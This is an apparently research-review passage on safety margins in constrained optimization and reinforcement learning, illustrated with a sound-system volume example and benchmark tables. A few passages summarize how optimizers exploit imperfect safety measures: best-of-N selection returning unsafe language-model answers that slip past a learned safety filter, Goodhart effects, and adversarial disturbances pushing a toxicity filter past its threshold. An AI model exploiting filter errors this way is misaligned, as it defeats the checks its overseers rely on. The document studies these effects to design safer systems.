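Conformal prediction sets the margin directly from past errors, without a formula for their distribution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives the standard method, which sorts K errors from smallest to largest and sets the margin to the one at position (K + 1)·(1 − ε), rounded up.

Suppose the designers compare the sound system's microphone with an accurate meter 99 times and want to limit the risk to 5 per cent. They use the 95th smallest error as the margin. If that error was a reading 2.1 dB too low, the limit becomes 77.9 dB. When the next error is ranked with the previous 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 5 in 100.

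A smaller target risk requires more data. With nine recordings and a 5 per cent target, the formula sets the margin to the tenth smallest of nine errors, which does not exist, so the margin is infinite. For a finite margin, the designers need at least 19 recordings at a 5 per cent target and 9,999 at 0.01 per cent. The stated probability is an average over all the sets of recordings they might have collected. The risk for the set they have may be somewhat higher, so Binny and Dixit choose their target with an extra allowance.

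The recordings should also be separate from the data that trained the predictor, because the predictor may fit its training data unusually well. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reuses the data but corrects for this. It places a chance constraint on an AI system's actions, for instance that a language model may produce harmful text in less than 1 per cent of cases. A classifier rates how safe each action is, and labelled test cases show how often it is wrong. Because those cases also help to train the classifier, the framework shifts the classifier's raw outputs in the unfavourable direction before counting its mistakes. This adds the margin to the estimated risk rather than to the limit, and the margin can be smaller when the test cases cover the possible situations more densely.

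In chemical process control, engineers often estimate errors by simulation. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) starts with all back-offs at zero and simulates the controller many times on plants varied at random within the model's uncertainty. It uses the gap between the planned and simulated values to estimate the back-off each limit needs. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on the probability that a run meets every limit, and looks for back-offs that raise this bound to the target. Because the controller runs in each simulation, the back-offs account for its corrections, as a tube does.

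*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) applies the same idea to learned policies and looks for the smallest sufficient back-off. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), 24 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs of a process met the constraints without back-offs, compared with 97 per cent with them.

The size of a back-off depends heavily on the model. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019) adjusted its back-offs over 16 rounds of simulation. For the same limits on nitrate concentration, the average back-off was 205.8 milligrams per litre with one version of the learned model and 34.2 with another. A back-off calculated from simulations also covers only the errors included in the simulated plants.

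### When the margin changes the errors

A margin calculated from recorded errors is reliable only if future errors resemble them. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the recorded and future errors, taken together, would be equally probable in any order. An optimizer can break this condition by using the margin, because the margin changes its behavior and so creates situations that differ from the recorded ones.

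Suppose that listeners move closer to the loudspeakers when the music is quieter, so that it is louder at their ears than the model predicts, and that each decibel of margin adds half a decibel to this error. The designers record errors with no margin and find that they need 2 dB. That is enough only for the system without a margin. Once the system uses a 2 dB margin, it needs 3 dB. With 3 dB it needs 3.5, and repeated recalibration brings the margin towards 4 dB, where it settles. If each decibel of margin added more than a decibel of error, the margin would keep growing with each recalibration.

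Binny and Dixit found that a calibrated margin can turn out too large or too small. They simulated vehicles that had to cross a circle without colliding, each predicting where the others would go. They calibrated the margin once, from 1,000 runs recorded before any vehicle used one. With two vehicles, only one of which used the margin, the other vehicle's true position fell outside the predicted region 0.3 per cent of the time, although the target allowed 15 per cent. The margin was too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, all using margins, the miss rate was 40.4 per cent against a target of 10 per cent, so the stated probability was clearly wrong. A miss does not always cause a collision, and only 2.33 per cent of those runs had one.

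To fix this, they recalibrated under the new behavior. They split the 1,000 runs into four rounds of 250 and calculated a new margin after each round, changing it gradually to avoid large swings. In the three-vehicle case, this cut the miss rate to 11 per cent. When they also retrained the predictor in each round, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent, with no collisions. They prove that the margin converges over successive rounds if any change in it causes a smaller change in the margin needed next, the same condition as in the loudspeaker example. Real systems may not meet this condition. Without retraining, the three-vehicle margins began to change again when the rounds continued.

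A system that recalibrates in this way may be unsafe in the early rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe by starting with a very large margin and reducing it cautiously. After each round they calculate the margin q that the latest data support. They then add an allowance for how much the next change of plan could alter other people's behavior. If r is the present margin, and each metre of change in the margin can shift others by at most κ metres, the next margin r′ must satisfy

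r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ).

They used this rule for a simulated quadcopter that flew among five others, with a starting margin of 8 metres and κ = 0.6. The first data supported a margin of about 1.31 metres, so the rule gave (1.31 + 0.6·8)/1.6, or about 3.8 metres. After five rounds the margin was close to 1 metre, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal. It never collided, either with this rule or with a margin calibrated only once. The other quadcopters had already learned to avoid collisions, and hardly changed their behavior in response.

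The difference was much larger when a simulated car encountered a pedestrian who moved away from it. With a margin calibrated only once, the pedestrian left the predicted region in nearly every run, although the target was at most 10 per cent. The cautious rule met the target throughout. Its guarantee requires a starting margin known to be safe and a valid bound on how strongly people react, and the designers may not know either. The convergence proof also requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter test did not satisfy this condition, but its margin settled anyway.

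### Margins that adapt during operation

A fixed margin has to cover the worst conditions the system may meet, so it reduces reward under ordinary conditions. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) let a robot recalculate its margin when conditions change, assuming that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, accounts for the change. A generative model learns in advance how other agents move at different densities. During operation, the robot observes the current density, uses the model to generate artificial examples for it, and calculates a new conformal margin from them.

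In the sound system, the corresponding quantity might be the number of people in the room. The margin could be 1 dB when the room is nearly empty and 4 dB when it is full. Rahaman and Deshmukh report that their planner stayed safe in simulations with several kinds of change. But the margin is only as good as the artificial examples, and it will not adjust for a change that the observed quantity does not reflect, such as a damaged microphone, which has the same effect however many people are in the room.

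The distance a system needs also depends on its motion. Freire and Nicotra (2024) use a dynamic safety margin in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*. It measures how close the system would come to its limits if it continued towards its current target. If a heavy motor turns the volume knob towards 78 dB and would overshoot to 79.2 dB before settling, the margin to the 80 dB limit is 0.8 dB. Once the level is steady at 78 dB, the margin is 2 dB.

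They prove that this quantity can serve as a control barrier function if the controller may move the target as well as the volume. When the predicted slack runs low, the controller can choose a lower target, so it always has a permitted action. In the terms used here, a dynamic safety margin is a predicted slack, not a reserve that the method keeps, and it can fall to zero. The prediction also assumes an accurate model and no disturbances, so designers still have to tighten the limit itself to allow for errors.

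## Where does the same optimizer settle under each method?

Suppose 80 dB is only the designers' estimate of the level at which the music begins to harm the listeners. In any room, the true limit is 80 dB plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1 dB. The system has no information about the error, so it uses 80 dB as the limit. If it settles with a slack of s decibels, the music is too loud whenever the true limit is more than s decibels below 80. This has probability Φ(−s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

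The table applies this formula to the levels derived in the earlier sections. The tightened constraint has a margin of 1.645 dB, which a normally distributed error exceeds 5 per cent of the time. The barrier parameter μ is 1.645 points, so the two methods give the same level when c is 1. Under the control barrier function, the system starts at 76 dB and spends 10 seconds raising the volume as fast as the function allows, with a decay rate α of 0.5 per second. The last column compares each result with the reward for playing at exactly 80 dB.

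| Method | Level and risk at c = 1 | Level and risk at c = 4 | Points given up at c = 1 and c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 80 dB, 50% | 80 dB, 50% | 0 and 0 |
| Fixed penalty, w = 2, amplifier limit 120 dB | 80 dB, 50% | 120 dB, almost 100% | 0 and 0 |
| Tightened constraint | 78.36 dB, 5% | 78.36 dB, 5% | 1.6 and 6.6 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 78.36 dB, 5% | 79.59 dB, 34% | 1.6 and 1.6 |
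| Control barrier function, after 10 seconds | 79.97 dB, 49% | 79.97 dB, 49% | 0.03 and 0.1 |

These risks are per room rather than per evening. The error in a room's limit stays the same from evening to evening, so a 5 per cent risk means the music is too loud every evening in 5 rooms out of 100 and never in the other 95.

The control barrier function lowers the risk only if the push towards the limit is brief. After 2 seconds, the risk is 7 per cent. With α at 0.1, the risk is 7 per cent after 10 seconds and 49 per cent after 50 seconds.

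### A fixed distance or a fixed loss

As c grows, the optimizer stays at the same distance from the limit under tightening, but moves closer to it under the barrier, where the lost reward stays fixed. At c = 1,000, the tightened constraint would still hold the risk at 5 per cent, but the optimizer would lose 1,645 points of reward. Under the barrier, it would still lose only 1.645 points, but the risk would be almost 50 per cent.

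If the designers know c and it never changes, they can get the same margin from either method by setting μ to 1.645·c. At c = 4, that is 6.58 points. But if c later falls to 1 and μ stays at 6.58, the system will play at 73.4 dB, which is much quieter than a 5 per cent risk requires.

Tightening suits an error of known size. The distance the true limit might be from 80 dB doesn't depend on how many points a decibel earns, so the slack that covers the error shouldn't depend on c either. The designers do have to know the size of the error, because a margin of 1.645 dB leaves a risk of 21 per cent if the standard deviation is really 2 dB.

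A barrier suits a margin that would greatly reduce the objective and isn't strictly necessary, because μ caps the loss. With several limits, the barrier leaves the most slack where each unit of slack reduces the objective least. At μ = 1.645, a limit with a multiplier of 0.1 gets a margin of about 16 dB, while one with a multiplier of 4 gets 0.4 dB. This allocation is sensible when only a small loss is acceptable, but the limits that get the smallest margins are just as likely to be wrong as the others.

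### The same pattern in a satellite design

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, optimized two telecommunication satellites that share a rocket to maximize the number of years the first satellite could hold its position in orbit. The best design was exactly at two limits, one on the time the satellite takes to reach its orbit and one on its propellant. The researchers then tightened both limits by one, two and three standard deviations (σ) of the uncertain quantities.

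| Design | Risk of exceeding the time limit | Risk of exceeding the propellant limit | Lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 |
| Margins of 1σ | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 |
| Margins of 2σ | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 |
| Margins of 3σ | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
| Chance constraints | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

The risks are close to the 50, 16, 2.3 and 0.1 per cent expected if the error is normally distributed. Each extra σ of margin shortened the lifetime by about four months.

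In the last row, the optimizer estimated the probability of breaking each limit for every design it considered. It found a design that was almost as reliable as the one with 3σ margins and had eight more months of lifetime. This may be because the fixed margins were based on the spread of errors at the original design, whereas this search could move to a design that the errors affect less. Each step of the search took about 100 times as long.

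### Choosing among many noisy estimates

An error in a room's limit applies to every plan the system could choose there, so the risk doesn't depend on how many plans it compares. The risk does depend on that number when each plan has its own error.

Suppose now that the true limit is exactly 80 dB and the system can choose among several loudspeaker arrangements. A simulation predicts the loudness at the listeners' ears for each arrangement, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1 dB. All the arrangements are actually equally loud at the same volume setting. The system is rewarded for a high setting, so it picks the arrangement that seems to allow the highest one, which is the arrangement whose loudness the simulation underestimates the most. It then turns up the volume until the predicted loudness reaches the tightened limit of 78.36 dB.

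| Arrangements compared | Average error for the chosen one | Average true loudness | Risk of exceeding 80 dB | Margin needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 dB | 78.4 dB | 5% | 1.6 dB |
| 3 | 0.85 dB | 79.2 dB | 14% | 2.1 dB |
| 10 | 1.54 dB | 79.9 dB | 40% | 2.6 dB |
| 100 | 2.51 dB | 80.9 dB | 99.4% | 3.3 dB |

The music stays within the true limit only if none of the n errors is larger than the margin, so the risk of exceeding the limit is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. A logarithmic barrier with μ = 1.645 and c = 1 gives the same figures because it also brings the estimated slack to 1.645 dB.

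Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The average errors for three and ten options come from their calculations, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* along with a short proof. Suppose every estimate is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose error averages zero. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the same effect regressional Goodhart and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it.

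The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the optimizer then tends to choose the option that is actually best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, more than twice the figure originally published. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.07 standard deviations. Errors that the options share also weaken the effect.

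Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. If the designers knew that all the arrangements were equally loud, for example, they would ignore the differences between the predictions. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities.

The other remedy is a larger margin, and the last column of the table shows that it grows slowly with the number of options. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove a similar result without assuming normal errors. If a program estimates the probability of a violation from n independent samples for each of K candidates, then with 95 per cent confidence no accepted candidate's true probability exceeds the permitted one by more than

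√(ln(2K/0.05)/(2n)).

With 349 samples and 17 candidates, this allowance is about 10 percentage points, so if the permitted risk is 20 per cent, the true risk could be about 30 per cent. A hundred times as many candidates would raise the allowance only to about 13 points.

Kim and Jang also tested selection in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where a program had to maximize survival within a budget of treatments. They added errors of 15 per cent to the estimates. One rule required only that a strategy's estimated average use of treatments be within the budget. At the budget where this rule did worst, in 18.7 per cent of cases it picked a strategy whose true average use exceeded the budget. Overall, it did so in 8.0 per cent of cases with 21 candidate strategies and in 4.6 per cent with seven.

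This mistake never occurred under a chance constraint with a permitted risk of 20 per cent. But the survival rate under that constraint was 9.3 to 26.6 percentage points lower than under the best strategy with an average cost within the limit, whereas under the first rule it was at most 3.5 points lower. Most of the chance constraint's loss came from its stricter requirement, since the loss averaged 14.3 points even with perfect estimates.

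A larger search is more dangerous if the unsafe plans that pass the test also tend to earn the highest rewards. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a program that samples N answers from a language model, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Suppose one sampled answer in a hundred is unsafe, passes the filter and scores higher than any safe answer. The program then returns an unsafe answer about 63 per cent of the time when N is 100 and 99 per cent when N is 500. As N grows, the risk approaches certainty if very high scores are sufficiently more common among accepted unsafe answers than among accepted safe ones. This can happen however small the filter's average error is.

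Wachi and colleagues also prove that a program can cap this risk for any N by limiting how far its final choice departs from a random pick among the accepted answers. This limits how much the search adds to the filter's mistakes, but the unsafe answers that passed the filter are still candidates.

The loudspeaker table assumes that the errors stay the same size as the search widens. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) warns that aggressive optimization moves towards regions where estimates are less reliable. If that happens, the margin has to grow faster than it does in the table.

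### Combining the methods

The designers can put a logarithmic barrier on top of a tightened limit. If the margin is m, the system maximizes

c·x + μ·ln(80 − m − x),

and it settles with a slack of m + μ/c. With both m and μ at 1.645 and the original error in the limit, the level is 76.7 dB at c = 1, with a risk of 0.05 per cent. At c = 4 it is 77.9 dB, with a risk of 2 per cent. However large c becomes, the risk never exceeds 5 per cent, because the system cannot use up the tightened part of the margin. The barrier adds slack when slack is cheap. The price is the sum of the two losses, c·m + μ, which comes to 3.3 points at c = 1 and 8.2 points at c = 4.

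A control barrier function also works well with a tightened limit. Under a persistent push, the risk then approaches 5 per cent instead of 50, and the margin can absorb a small overshoot from a disturbance.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines all three ideas in a filter for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The filter must keep a toxicity score below a threshold. It moves the threshold inward by a margin and places a logarithmic barrier at this inner limit. It also sets a target for the slack, larger than the margin, and makes the slack grow whenever it is below that target. An ordinary control barrier function would let the slack keep shrinking. In a sound system with an inner limit of 78.36 dB and a target level of 76 dB, a persistent optimizer would settle at 76 dB for any value of c, as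 it would if the designers had tightened the limit by 4 dB.

Singh and colleagues simulated a tiny transformer with two tokens (units of text), a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and a target slack of 0.3. In 150 runs without disturbances, neither the combined filter nor an ordinary control barrier function let the score cross the threshold. The smallest slack in each run had a median of 0.34 with the combined filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one. The slack fell below the 0.1 margin in 1.3 per cent of the combined filter's runs. The proof rules this out for a filter that acts continuously, but the simulated filter acted in steps. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause.

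They then added an adversarial disturbance to the filter's corrections. At a strength of 0.10, the score crossed the threshold in 18 per cent of runs with the combined filter and 55 per cent with the ordinary one. At 0.20, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent. The combined filter also used more than fifty times as much control effort in the undisturbed runs. Because the ordinary filter had no margin, the test doesn't show whether the combined filter is better than an ordinary filter with a tightened threshold, which might have kept the same slack with much less effort.

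## Where do learned policies settle in experiments?

In most of the examples so far, the optimizer could calculate its reward and its slack exactly. A program that learns by reinforcement has to estimate both from practice runs. Its designers also tend to limit a different quantity. They assign a cost to every unsafe moment and require that

average total cost of a run ≤ d,

where d is the budget. If the sound system incurs a cost of 1 for every second above 80 dB and has a budget of 25 per evening, a policy that averages 15 loud seconds has a slack of 10.

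Most of the experiments below use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the locomotion tasks, robots such as Ant and Hopper earn reward for moving forward and receive a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching goals and receives costs for entering hazards. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the usual budget is a total cost of 25 per run, so a robot can exceed its speed limit in one step out of 40 over a full run and still meet the budget.

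### What an average budget allows

A limit on average cost is much weaker than a limit on every state, and individual runs can still exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the budget.

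They ran policies trained with standard algorithms 100 times each on three navigation tasks and averaged the cost of the ten worst runs. That average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget in all nine reported combinations of algorithm and task. Eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average across all runs. The exception was constrained policy optimization (CPO) on the PointGoal1 task, which had an average cost of 19. Its ten worst runs still averaged 139, and it earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best algorithms.

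### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the cost budget d, then every optimal policy under the budget has an average cost of exactly d. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards and costs, and it assumes that some policy meets the budget.

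The proof mixes two policies. Suppose that the best policy without a budget would average 125 loud seconds per evening, and that a cautious policy averages 15. The sound system could draw lots at the start of each evening, using the unrestricted policy with probability 1/11 and the cautious one otherwise. Its average would be

(10/11)·15 + (1/11)·125 = 25,

which meets the budget. The mixture also earns more than the cautious policy alone, because the unrestricted policy earns more. (If it didn't, the cautious policy would have the highest possible reward while meeting the budget, which the theorem rules out.) A policy that leaves some of its budget unspent can therefore always be improved. Fan and colleagues show that a single policy, with no draw at the start, can achieve the same averages as the mixture.

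The mixture also shows how little an average promises. On one evening in eleven, the listeners get 125 loud seconds, five times the budget.

A neural network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and its training may stop at a policy that is only better than its close neighbours. The theorem therefore says where the best policy is, not where training ends. For a policy that has stopped short of its budget, Fan and colleagues calculate what a small increase in cost would bring. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of average reward and average cost with respect to the network's parameters. Spending a share β of the slack changes the reward by about

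β · slack · (g_r·g_c)/‖g_c‖².

The last factor is a local version of the multiplier λ. If it is 0.4 and the slack is 10, using half the slack adds about 2 points of reward. If it is zero or negative, raising the cost in this way doesn't increase reward, so a cautious policy isn't necessarily losing any.

### An algorithm that aims for the limit

Fan and colleagues use this result to design a learning algorithm that moves the policy's cost toward the budget. One part of each update changes the policy in a direction that raises the reward while leaving the cost the same, to a first approximation. The other part changes the cost in proportion to its distance from the budget, lowering it when the policy is over budget and raising it when the policy is under.

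With exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the cost converges to the budget from either side, even when the budget doesn't restrict the best policy. Suppose the sound system's reward peaks at 70 dB and its limit is 80 dB. If only the volume can be adjusted, every change alters the loudness, so the first part of the update is zero. The second part then raises the volume to 80 dB, although listeners and designers would both prefer 70. The method therefore suits problems where the designers already know that the limit lowers the best achievable reward.

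The experiment compared the boundary-seeking method with two other algorithms on one navigation task, PointGoal1. The boundary-seeking method earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below it. Fan and colleagues measured success by the absolute difference between cost and limit, so a cost of 20 scores no better than a cost of 30.

### Putting a barrier into the training objective

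A designer who wants slack can add a logarithmic barrier to the learning objective. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu proposed in 2020, adds μ·ln(d − cost) to the estimated reward, where d is the budget and the cost is the estimated average for the new policy. In theory, the policy settles with a slack of μ/λ. But the logarithm is undefined when a policy is over budget, as an untrained robot's policy often is. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) lists the need for a starting policy within the budget as one of IPO's drawbacks.

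Several later methods therefore use a relaxed barrier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, use a linear smoothed version. They also train two networks to predict the cost and take the higher prediction, because a single network may underestimate violations.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier of the same general shape. The penalty is −(1/τ)·ln(slack), where τ is a parameter, until the slack falls to 1/τ². From there, and beyond the limit, it rises in a straight line with slope τ, as a fixed penalty with weight τ would. In the sound system, with τ = 10, the slack is 0.1 dB when c is 1 and 0.02 dB when c is 5. If c is greater than 10, each extra decibel earns more than the straight line takes away, and the system plays as loudly as the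 amplifier allows.

Yang and colleagues add a bonus for exploring near the limit to encourage behavior that stays within it. The bonus is larger for actions that strongly affect the cost. But their formula uses the absolute size of an action's effect, so an action that raises the expected cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

A permeable barrier is gentler still. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, use the softplus function, (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(β·v)), where v is the cost minus the budget. Well below the budget the penalty is almost zero, and well above it the penalty rises at a rate of 1. At the budget itself the rate is one half. If the sound system used this penalty on decibels above 80, with β = 1, it would settle where

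c = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 80))).

The level settles at 77.8 dB when c is 0.1, 80 dB when c is 0.5 and 82.2 dB when c is 0.9. If c is 1 or more, only the amplifier limits the level. A permeable barrier therefore leaves slack only when the incentive is less than half of the penalty's full weight.

### A barrier around each update

Other methods leave the reward unchanged and restrict how the policy may change. A common precaution in reinforcement learning is a trust region, which limits how different the new policy may be from the old one, so that estimates are used only for policies similar to those already tried. At every update, CPO looks for the policy in the trust region with the highest estimated reward, subject to the hard constraint that its estimated cost is within the budget.

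C-TRPO, an earlier method by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, changes the shape of the trust region instead. It adds a barrier term to the measure of difference between the two policies. If an update would use a share f of the remaining slack, the term is

−f − ln(1 − f).

Using half the slack adds 0.19 to the measured difference, using 90 per cent adds 1.40, and using all of it adds an infinite amount. Because the total difference has a cap, the program can make large changes that don't affect the cost, but any change that uses up most of the slack must be small.

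C3PO, introduced in the paper on central path methods cited earlier, is an approximation that needs less computation. Each update may use a share w of the remaining slack, and anything beyond that incurs a penalty with fixed weight κ. Milosevic and colleagues set w to 0.05 and κ to 30. Apart from the penalty, this is the rule for a discrete-time control barrier function with γ = 0.05. As with that rule, a policy that took its full share at every update would have used more than 99 per cent of its slack after 100 updates. If a policy is already over budget, the penalty applies to any update that doesn't bring the estimated cost back within budget.

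Because the barrier recedes, whatever slack remains at the end of training is not a margin that C3PO or C-TRPO is designed to keep.

### Eight tasks with a budget of 25

Milosevic and colleagues trained each method on eight tasks for 10 million steps, with five random seeds. The table gives the average reward and cost at the end of training.

| Task | CPO: reward, cost | C-TRPO: reward, cost | C3PO: reward, cost |
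|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,106, 25.1 | 3,019, 13.2 | 3,043, 15.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824, 23.1 | 2,841, 12.1 | 2,458, 13.3 |
| Hopper | 1,696, 25.7 | 1,621, 17.7 | 1,674, 9.9 |
| Humanoid | 5,569, 16.2 | 5,746, 12.2 | 5,389, 1.2 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8, 23.1 | 29.5, 20.2 | 25.9, 5.0 |
| PointGoal | 20.4, 28.2 | 19.3, 23.3 | 23.8, 37.9 |
| PointPush | 0.7, 28.9 | 1.0, 25.3 | 4.5, 20.2 |
| CarButton | 1.1, 33.5 | 1.1, 34.0 | 2.3, 53.4 |

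On Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, CPO finished within 2 points of the cost budget, as one would expect of a hard constraint. C-TRPO finished 7 to 13 points below the budget, with reward between 4.4 per cent lower and 0.6 per cent higher than CPO's. Costs on Ant varied between seeds by about 9 points either way for C-TRPO and 11 for CPO, so five seeds give only a rough estimate of the difference.

The barrier-based methods sometimes exceeded the budget. C-TRPO exceeded it on CarButton and, by a fraction of a point, on PointPush. C3PO exceeded it on PointGoal and reached more than twice the budget on CarButton, where it also earned more reward than CPO or C-TRPO. CPO exceeded the budget on five tasks, on two of them by less than a point.

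The permeable barrier did worst on CarButton, with a cost of 125. In the original tests by Dey and colleagues, its cost was 24 on a task of the same name, and it exceeded the budget on only one of eight tasks, by 2 points. Milosevic and colleagues suspect that the method lacks a penalty weight. Dey and colleagues describe a weight that grows with each violation, but the formula for their final objective omits it. Without the weight, the penalty rises by at most 1 point per unit of cost, so a larger reward per unit of cost would outweigh it.

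### Results from other laboratories

Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine tasks, again with a budget of 25 and five seeds. They averaged the last 100 rounds of training, whereas Milosevic and colleagues used only the final policy. The gap between the two trust-region methods on Ant almost disappeared, with a cost of 19.6 for CPO and 18.0 for C-TRPO. On Hopper, the cost was 28.1 for CPO and 23.2 for C-TRPO. C-TRPO exceeded the budget on three of the four navigation tasks. The large slack in the first table thus partly reflects how the researchers trained and measured the policies.

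The new method in this comparison, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), adjusts a multiplier during training, as Lagrangian methods do, and has no barrier. Such multipliers react late, so the cost swings back and forth across the budget. CSPO adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over budget. The correction is smaller where the cost responds strongly to small changes in the policy, because a large correction there would overshoot.

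CSPO's correction is zero within the budget, so it doesn't reward policies for staying further below the limit. It nevertheless met the budget on all nine tasks. On all four navigation tasks it finished within 2 points of the limit, but its cost was only 7.1 on Hopper and 4.8 on Swimmer. Its reward on Hopper was 1,692, compared with 1,597 for C-TRPO at a cost of 23.2. An algorithm can evidently use less than half of its budget and still match the reward of competing algorithms. This is consistent with the boundary theorem, since these algorithms may not have found the best policy.

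IPO exceeded the budget on eight of the nine tasks in this comparison, on seven of eight in Dey and colleagues' table and on three of four in Yang and colleagues' table, even though it should have been the most cautious method because its barrier never recedes. A likely reason is that the barrier acts on an estimated cost and updates take finite steps, so a policy can cross the limit before the estimate shows it. All three teams were also testing IPO against their own methods, and may have tuned it less carefully.

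Yang and colleagues used much looser limits, set at half the cost a robot incurred when trained without any limit. Their proactive method finished slightly below the limit on all four locomotion tasks, and no other method that met the limits earned more reward.

| Task | Limit | Cost of the proactive method | Slack as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239 | 4.4% |
| Walker | 333 | 313 | 6.0% |
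| Ant | 465 | 449 | 3.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 432 | 4.0% |

IPO earned more reward on Ant and HalfCheetah, but only by exceeding the limits by about 9 per cent on Ant and 6 per cent on HalfCheetah. The comparison is the clearest case in these experiments of a barrier working as intended, though the method also includes the exploration bonus, and the main results don't separate the bonus's effect from the barrier's.

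### Is unspent budget wasted?

Fan and colleagues regard slack as reward that a better algorithm could recover. Milosevic and colleagues also want to reach the constrained optimum, but they found that staying within the budget from early in training seemed to improve the final reward. They suggest that a program that reaches the limit too soon may get stuck at a mediocre policy. On this view, slack is useful during training even if the designers want none at the end.

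The reward lost to slack depends on the task. On Ant, ordinary training without a budget earned a reward of 5,402 at a cost of 887, or about 2.7 extra points of reward per extra unit of cost compared with CPO. At that rate, C-TRPO's 12 extra units of slack would reduce reward by about 32 points, or 1 per cent, far less than the variation between seeds. The rate could be higher near the budget, where each unit of cost probably adds more reward. On PointGoal, C3PO earned 4.5 points more than C-TRPO at an extra cost of 14.6. At that rate, 10 units of slack would reduce reward by about 3 points, or 16 per cent of C-TRPO's reward. These figures are rough because they compare different algorithms, but they suggest why the boundary-seeking method did well on a navigation task.

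Slack protects against errors in measuring the cost. If the robot's detector misses one violation in ten, a policy with a measured cost of 25 has a true cost of about 27.8, while one with a measured cost of 13.2 has a true cost of 14.7. For a designer who doubts the detector, or who chose the limit of 25 because it was a round number, giving up 1 per cent of the reward seems worthwhile.

A policy can stay under an average cost budget without keeping a safe distance from danger. A robot with a cost of 13 breaks its speed limit an average of 13 times per run, and its objective treats small and large violations the same.

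Whether slack protects the worst runs also depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming trained Lagrangian methods with budgets lower than the real one, which is constraint tightening applied to an average. On the two locomotion tasks with the worst extremes, this brought the average of the worst tenth of runs within the real budget without a collapse in reward. Other methods they tried did as well.

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs on navigation tasks crowded with hazards, and none worked. One family gave the program its remaining budget as an input, and another penalized the predicted worst cases instead of the average. On PointGoal1, rewards fell towards zero as the constraints tightened, while the ten worst runs still averaged more than about 130 on the safety measure. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a program can control its worst runs only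 if it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and well rewarded. Such runs are common in locomotion, but in the navigation tasks the safe runs were either rare or earned very little, so a larger margin mostly trained the robot to stop attempting the task.

Constraining each action can lead to far fewer collisions than setting an average budget. Kim and colleagues report 3 collisions in 10 million actions with a framework that deliberately overestimates the risk of every action, while Lagrangian methods with a similar reward had between 1,000 and 3,000. The framework assumes that a safe default action is always available, which an average budget doesn't require, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the cautious estimates.

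### Learning behind a safety filter

Designers can also train a program behind a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one, as in the quadratic programs described earlier. Suppose that at 79 dB the filter allows the volume to rise by at most 0.5 dB per second. Proposals of 3 and 30 dB per second both become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the program cannot learn that the second was much further from being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

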